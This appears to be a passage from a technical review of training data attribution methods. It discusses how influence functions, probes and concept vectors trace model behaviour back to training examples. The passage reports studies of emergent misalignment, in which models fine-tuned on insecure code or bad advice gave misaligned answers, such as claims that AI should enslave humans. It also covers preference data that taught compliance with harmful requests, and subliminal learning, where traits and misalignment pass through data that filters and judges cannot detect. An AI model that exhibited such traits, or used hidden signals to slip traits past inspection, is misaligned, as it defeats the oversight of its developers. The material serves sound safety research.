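A trace can point to the expected kind of data and still miss the examples that mattered. Bouadi, Bouarour and colleagues (2026) distinguished between the two in *From Behavior to Provenance*, using a tabular foundation model, which learns from many small tables how to predict a missing column in a new one. They generated 5,000 training tables and recorded how they made each one, including whether it had missing values or a "shortcut", a misleading clue to the answer. They then tested the model on 22 real datasets.

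They measured performance by ROC-AUC, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Retraining without the 5 per cent of tables that an influence function ranked highest lowered the average score by 0.013. Random removal lowered it by 0.002, with a standard deviation of 0.004 across four runs, and removing the lowest-ranked tables raised it by 0.003. The influence function had therefore found tables that improved performance, although the effect was small.

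The next table compares four methods. The first two columns of figures show how much more the model lost when the researchers removed a method's top choices instead of random tables, either from the whole dataset or from only the tables with shortcuts. The third covers errors due to shortcuts and shows how common shortcut tables were in the method's top 5 per cent, relative to their normal share. The last two show how well a method's rankings agreed across seeds and across checkpoints.

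| Method | Extra loss, all tables | Extra loss, shortcut tables | Shortcut tables in the top 5% | Agreement on single tables | Agreement on kinds of table |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influence function | 0.008 | 0.030 | 1.60 times | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| TracIn | 0.002 | 0.023 | 1.81 times | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| TRAK | 0.001 | 0.008 | 1.10 times | 0.78 | 0.84 |
| Similarity of internal activity | −0.005 | −0.002 | 1.00 times | 0.70 | 0.72 |

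TracIn found a larger share of the shortcut tables, but removing the tables selected by the influence function did more damage. Bouadi and colleagues conclude that finding the expected kind of data and finding the data that matters are different abilities. The conclusion is sensible, but this result supports it only weakly, because the 0.007 gap in damage between the two methods is not much larger than the variation between random removals.

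In the last row, rankings by similarity of internal activity agreed fairly well between runs, yet removing the top-ranked tables did no more damage than removing random ones. Agreement between runs doesn't guarantee accuracy, since a method that ranked tables by length would give the same ranking in every run. By contrast, *MathaMAGICal* found scores that were accurate within a run but almost unrelated between runs.

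### How far twelve methods agree

If different methods produced much the same ranking, a developer could use whichever needed the least computing. In *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) compared 12 methods on seven language models with 0.6 to 8 billion weights. They fine-tuned each model on five datasets and used every method to score 1,000 documents from each dataset. The methods used gradients, the model's internal activity, separate embedding models, or shared words.

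Rankings from gradients and from embeddings were almost uncorrelated. The researchers also tested whether one method's scores could predict which of two documents another method would rank higher. Guessing would be right half the time. Accuracy was consistently above 75 per cent only between methods that used the same kind of information. Among methods that used different kinds, only word overlap and embeddings predicted each other with more than 65 per cent accuracy. These patterns were similar across models.

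Schoenegger and Roth also found gradient methods that predicted each other's choices well despite a negligible rank correlation. They take this as a sign that such methods assign similar relative importance to documents. But their test fits a separate prediction rule for each question, and the rule can reverse the other method's order, so two methods with opposite rankings would get a perfect score. High accuracy on this test is not enough to justify replacing one method with another.

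Individual results suggest why the methods differ. BM25 often matched documents because they shared a prompt template. Methods based on gradients and internal activity sometimes grouped refusals of unsafe requests with statements about the model's knowledge cutoff, which have little vocabulary in common but are both stock responses.

The study measured agreement between methods and did not check any ranking's accuracy by retraining. Still, if two methods rank the same documents in unrelated orders, they can't both be accurate about the same effect. A developer who wants a quick method to shortlist documents for a slower one should follow Schoenegger and Roth's advice and choose two methods that use the same kind of information, then test the final list by removing those documents and retraining.

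### Choosing the unit

The right unit depends on how the developer will use the answer. To investigate one deployed model, the developer can use scores for single blocks, provided they predict the effect of retraining in that run. Choosing data for the next model requires a unit whose effect holds when the random seed changes, because a fine trace can be correct for one run and still be useless for predicting the next.

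Before filtering single documents out of future training data, a developer should trace the behaviour in at least two runs and compare the rankings. If the rankings barely agree, removing the top documents from the next run is unlikely to do more than removing random documents of the same kind. In that case, the developer should look for a larger unit, such as a source or a format, that stands out in every run. In the study by Bouadi and colleagues, for all four methods, rankings of kinds of table agreed slightly better than rankings of single tables. In *MathaMAGICal*, only the family patterns carried over.

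Adding up block scores is not enough to judge the group the blocks belong to. In *MathaMAGICal*, worked examples had an average score near zero because their helpful and harmful blocks nearly cancelled out, yet a model trained without them solved no test problems. The scores can suggest which group to test, but the developer has to delete the whole group, retrain with several seeds and compare the result with random deletions of the same size.

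## Tracing misbehaviour learned in fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can give a model a fault that no training example displays. In emergent misalignment, a model fine-tuned on one narrow kind of bad behaviour also behaves badly on unrelated subjects. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The resulting model gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 20 per cent of the time, such as illegal advice or claims that AI should enslave humans, while the original model gave none. With GPT-4.1, the rate was about 50 per cent.

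Comparing the model before and after fine-tuning is enough to identify the stage, and control experiments narrow the cause further. Models fine-tuned on secure code did not become misaligned in this way, nor did models trained on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for example for teaching. So neither fine-tuning on code nor the insecure code itself is enough to cause the misalignment. Betley and colleagues suggest that the model generalizes from the intent the assistant appears to have. They also found the effect in a base model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, so it does not depend on earlier training as an assistant.

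The stage-level answer tells a developer which dataset to drop. It leaves open whether all the examples contributed equally, and what in them mattered.

### Turning a judge's score into a gradient

Gradient methods need a behaviour they can differentiate, but misalignment has no single target text. A developer can ask another language model to judge each answer, but the judge's score has no gradient with respect to the weights of the model being judged.

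Quirke and colleagues describe a way around this, borrowed from GRPO. The developer samples several answers to each question and has the judge score them. If rᵢ is the score of answer yᵢ and r̄ is the average score for that question, the gradient to trace is

q = Σ (rᵢ − r̄)·∇log p(yᵢ)

Apart from a constant factor, this estimates how the model's average score would change with its parameters. Suppose three answers score 9, 7 and 2 for alignment. The average is 6, so their gradients get weights of 3, 1 and −4. Anything that contributes equally to all three gradients, such as writing in English, cancels out because the weights add up to zero. The differences between the good and bad answers remain. Reversing the sign traces misalignment instead of alignment.

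As in GRPO, a question contributes nothing if all its answers get the same score. The trace also inherits the judge's mistakes, so if the judge wrongly penalizes bluntness, the trace will identify examples that teach bluntness.

### The most and least influential bad advice

Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues used this approach to study which examples cause emergent misalignment (*The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, September 2026). They fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, and did the same with bad advice on cars and education. They sampled ten answers to each of 44 questions and had another model score them from 0 to 9, counting anything below 3 as misaligned. They used these scores as weights to rank the training examples, both with EK-FAC and with a simpler comparison of gradient directions.

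To test the rankings, they removed a fifth of the career advice, selected in several ways, and retrained the model. Each result combines 12 runs, across four initializations and three data orders. The baseline, WildGuard, is a classifier that detects harmful requests and responses without using the fine-tuned model.

| Examples removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None | about 45% |
| Random fifth | little change |
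| Most influential fifth | about 40% |
| Least influential fifth | almost 55% |
| Most harmful fifth, according to WildGuard | no significant change |
| Least harmful fifth, according to WildGuard | about 47% |

The examples differ in their effects, and a harmfulness score captures only part of the difference. Deleting the worst examples is a poor fix because it still leaves 40 per cent of answers misaligned. The data is highly redundant, since training on a random 5 per cent, about 295 examples, produced slightly more misalignment than training on all of it. The misalignment rate ranged from about 20 to 60 per cent depending on which 5 per cent the researchers chose.

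They also sorted the data into ten equal groups by influence and trained a model on each. Training on the most influential group gave a rate about 20 percentage points higher than training on a random tenth of the data, and training on the least influential group gave a rate about 20 points lower. Between these two groups, the rate mostly fell as influence fell, so the scores are informative across the whole dataset.

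The highest-ranked examples tend to be flagrantly wrong. One tells a paralegal who wants to learn programming to study COBOL or get a certificate in typewriting. Another tells someone returning to work to explain their career gap by claiming to have been an undercover agent. The lowest-ranked examples are often merely unhelpful, such as one recommending a beginners' course to an engineer with 14 years of experience. But ratings for wrongness and overconfidence correlated only moderately with influence, and selecting data by these ratings changed the misalignment rate less than selecting by influence did. Paulo and colleagues say they have no convincing explanation of what makes an example influential.

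Part of the difference may come from how well each example teaches the narrow task. Models trained on the least influential fifth of the data gave bad advice in the training domain just under 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 95 per cent for models trained on the full dataset.

Another experiment mixed bad advice with an equal amount of good advice. WildGuard separated the two almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.9998, while EK-FAC scored 0.9171. Removing EK-FAC's top fifth lowered misalignment slightly more than removing WildGuard's, even though EK-FAC's included fewer bad examples. The tabular models trained on shortcuts showed a similar but weaker pattern.

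The rankings were fairly stable for one model, with correlations of 0.75 to 0.85 between seeds. They agreed less between models, where most correlations were between 0.3 and 0.6 for car advice and some were negative for the other two datasets. Filtering OLMo's data with scores from Qwen or Llama models still helped, but generally less than using OLMo's own scores. One blacklist may therefore not suit every model that a developer fine-tunes on the same data.

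### Directions in place of target answers

Instead of grading answers, a developer can trace a concept vector, v, such as the model's internal direction for "evil". *Concept Influence* puts the activity along v into the influence formula, then simplifies the formula in steps:

1. Replace the inverse Hessian with the identity matrix, which ignores the curvature of the loss.
2. Ignore how the weights connect the activity on the test prompt to the activity on the training example. The score becomes v·∇L, where the gradient is now taken with respect to the layer's activity and not the weights.
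3. Approximate that gradient by the difference between the model's activity on the training answer and on the answer it would have given itself. The score is the part of this difference that lies along v, known as the projection difference.
4. Leave out the model's own answer and use only the activity on the training answer. This is the vector filter.

The last step saves the most work, but the vector filter can then give a high score to an example that would change the model little in training because the model would already have given a similar answer. The table shows the time each method took to score 1,000 examples.

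| Method | Time |
|---|---|
| Vector filter | 57 s |
| Projection difference | 142 s |
| Influence function | 1,161 s |
| Concept Influence | 1,170 s |

The last two figures exclude fitting the inverse Hessian, so the real gap is larger. Concept Influence takes practically no more time than an ordinary influence function.

The paper tested the methods by filtering four datasets, each half harmless and half harmful, and retraining Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on the filtered data. Concept Influence did better than ordinary influence functions on all four. The simple probes were competitive when the training data resembled the bad behaviour, as with misaligned opinions and bad medical advice. They were unreliable on less similar data, such as mathematics problems with wrong working, where the vector filter sometimes failed entirely to find the harmful examples. This is a serious weakness for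 tracing emergent misalignment, where the training data and the resulting behaviour can be about very different things.

The probes did well on ordinary data. OpenAssistant is a set of human-written conversations, of which 2 to 3 per cent are toxic. Fine-tuning a base model on the English conversations raised its instruction-following score from 38 to 67, but also its "evil" score from about 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100. Training on only the 5 per cent that the vector filter rated safest gave the same instruction-following score and an evil score of 0.8.

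A direction can also help explain a list of training examples. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They grouped the examples by the features they activated and added up the influence of each group. For a violent answer about revenge that also mentioned identity checks and speech laws, ordinary influence functions highlighted features for legal terms and tax relief, while Concept Influence highlighted features for conspiracy theories, criminality and historical oppression. Removing whole groups chosen by Concept Influence also changed the trait more than removing groups chosen by ordinary influence functions.

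### Preference data that taught compliance

Most of these tests use harmful data that researchers planted. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) instead traces an accidental fault in OLMo 2 7B. After supervised fine-tuning, the model refused certain harmful requests, with or without a formatting instruction such as a limit of 50 words. After DPO, it still refused the plain requests but complied when they included a formatting instruction.

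Comparing checkpoints had thus already singled out DPO. To find the responsible examples among its 378,000 preference pairs, Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models, built two kinds of vector from the activity of the model as it was before DPO:

- The behaviour vector is the activity on the later model's compliant answer minus the activity on the earlier model's refusal, averaged over 150 prompts.
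- The vector for a training pair is the activity on the preferred answer minus the activity on the rejected one.

Pairs whose vectors point in the same direction as the behaviour vector rank highest. In the top-ranked pairs, the preferred answer complied with a harmful or explicit request and the rejected answer refused.

Removing the top 30,000 pairs and repeating DPO reduced the harmful behaviour by 63 per cent, without lowering scores on mathematics or instruction following. Swapping the preferred and rejected answers in those pairs reduced it by 78 per cent, with a small loss in mathematics. Twenty language models had generated the answers, and the coarser step of removing the data from the four worst reduced the behaviour by 84 per cent. If each model contributed equally, those four supplied about 76,000 pairs, so part of this larger effect may come from removing more data.

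Running Goodfire's probe took about 12 hours on an H100 GPU (roughly $30), not counting the work of building it. A gradient method adapted from LESS took 128 hours ($320), and scoring every pair with GPT-5-mini cost $500. The probe beat both methods when 30,000 pairs were removed, though they did better at the smallest removal tested. A probe is therefore the sensible first choice when the training examples resemble the fault. Lee, Cho and colleagues (2025) point out in *Interpretation Meets Safety* that similarity alone does not establish a cause, and Goodfire's evidence for one comes from the retraining.

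### Tracing one component or a fitted policy

Some researchers also trace individual parts of the model to training data. In *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Chen, Luo and Pan (2026) replaced the test loss in the influence formula with a measure of how well one component performs its function, and used only that component's weights. They applied this method to induction heads, which are attention components that make B more likely after A if "A B" appeared earlier in the text.

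In Pythia models with 14 million to 160 million weights, they removed up to 10 per cent of the training samples during the period when these heads form. Removing the most influential samples delayed or suppressed the heads, and duplicating them sped up their formation. Random changes of the same size had little effect. Many of the most influential samples were repetitive, such as XML, LaTeX and strings of the same few letters. But the altered models eventually reached similar levels, so these samples mainly affected how fast the heads formed. On models with 1 and 7 billion weights, the researchers inspected the most influential samples but did not retrain the models.

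This also explains how the data affected behaviour, because the model's ability to learn from examples in its prompt rose and fell with the induction heads. But it requires a component whose function researchers already understand, and nobody has isolated one for most kinds of misbehaviour.

Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026), in *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, avoid this requirement by fitting a simple model of the behaviour. For refusals by Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, they selected 75 sparse autoencoder features and fitted a linear rule

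W = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹·XᵀY

X holds the features' activity on each test prompt, Y holds the log-probability that the model begins its response with "I can't", and W holds the weight of each feature in the rule. For each of 200 training pairs, the researchers took one gradient step, measured the changes in X and Y, and calculated the resulting change in W. The result shows which features a training pair strengthens or weakens, and whether it does so by changing the model's internal activity (X) or its tendency to refuse (Y).

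Individual pairs often had their largest effect on a feature they were not meant to change. Retraining without such pairs improved accuracy by up to 4.5 percentage points. But the rule describes the model only roughly. On a mixture of harmful and harmless prompts, it predicted refusals correctly 69.6 per cent of the time, while always guessing the more common outcome would have scored 68.0 per cent. On a balanced set of harmful prompts, it scored 63.9 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for always guessing the same outcome. An explanation based on the rule's weights can therefore miss most of what determines a refusal.

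### Subliminal learning

The results of all these methods would be hard to check by reading the responsible data if that data looked innocent. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) describes such a case, in which a "student" model acquires a trait from a "teacher" model's output that has no visible connection to the trait.

In the main experiment of the later journal version, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) told GPT-4.1 nano that it loved owls and had it continue sequences of numbers. They discarded outputs that were not in the required number format and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on 10,000 of the remaining ones. The copy then named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60 per cent of the time, up from 12 per cent. Fine-tuning on numbers from a model that had not been given the instruction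 had no comparable effect.

Misalignment also passed from teacher to student in this way. The teacher was GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on insecure code, and the filter also removed 34 numbers with bad associations, such as 666. About 10 per cent of the student's answers were misaligned, compared with less than 1 per cent for students of well-behaved teachers. When the training data was instead correct solutions to school mathematics problems, filtered for any sign of misalignment, the rate was about 8 per cent.

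Searching this data for owls or violence finds nothing because the researchers designed it to exclude such references. Neither their own inspection nor a judge model reliably found the trait, and showing the data to the model in a prompt did not transmit it. The trait passed reliably only between models with the same or closely matched starting weights. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which reportedly share starting weights, could pass traits to each other.

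A short calculation shows why shared starting weights matter. Suppose the teacher's weights differ from the student's by a small change Δ, and J describes how the outputs on the training prompts respond to a change in the weights. The outputs then differ by about JΔ. If the student takes one small step, with learning rate η, to reduce the squared difference, its weights move by ηJᵀJΔ. The inner product of this movement with Δ is

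η·‖JΔ‖²

which cannot be negative, whatever the prompts are about. The student therefore moves towards the teacher in general, not only on number sequences. Cloud and colleagues prove a more general version. It covers one small step, so it does not guarantee that a visible trait will appear after full training.

Later work found the effect to be fragile. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) studied open models fine-tuned with LoRA adapters. The effect was strongest at intermediate adapter sizes, such as rank 8 for cats and rank 64 for eagles in Qwen2.5-7B, and disappeared when they trained all the weights. They could not check this for the GPT models, because OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

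The effect also depended on the system prompt. The table shows how often the Qwen student's answers mentioned a wolf after training with rank-32 adapters on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher.

| System prompt in fine-tuning | Tested with Qwen prompt | Tested with no prompt | Tested with ChatGPT prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You are Qwen..." | 50.4% | 12.9% | 19.9% |
| None | 2.3% | 16.0% | 18.8% |
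| "You are ChatGPT..." | 0.7% | 13.0% | 95.7% |

In each column, the rate is highest where the test prompt matches the one used in fine-tuning. An investigator who tested the first model without a system prompt could easily conclude that the numbers were harmless.

Nief and colleagues also describe earlier work that traced the effect to "divergent" tokens, where the teacher and student would predict different numbers. Leaving these tokens out of the training loss eliminated the effect. The cause can therefore lie in individual tokens that mean nothing to a reader, but finding them requires knowing which teacher to compare.

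That information comes from provenance, and Cloud and colleagues recommend that safety evaluations track the origins of data and models as well as behaviour. If the records show that a misaligned model related to the student generated the data, the data is suspect however clean it looks. Data from an unrelated model may still be unsafe, since Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, report a modified form of the effect that works whichever model produced the data. Provenance alone doesn't show that the data caused the trait, but it makes a direct test possible. Investigators can generate the same kind of data with a clean copy of the teacher, retrain the student on it with the same settings and prompt, and see whether the trait disappears.
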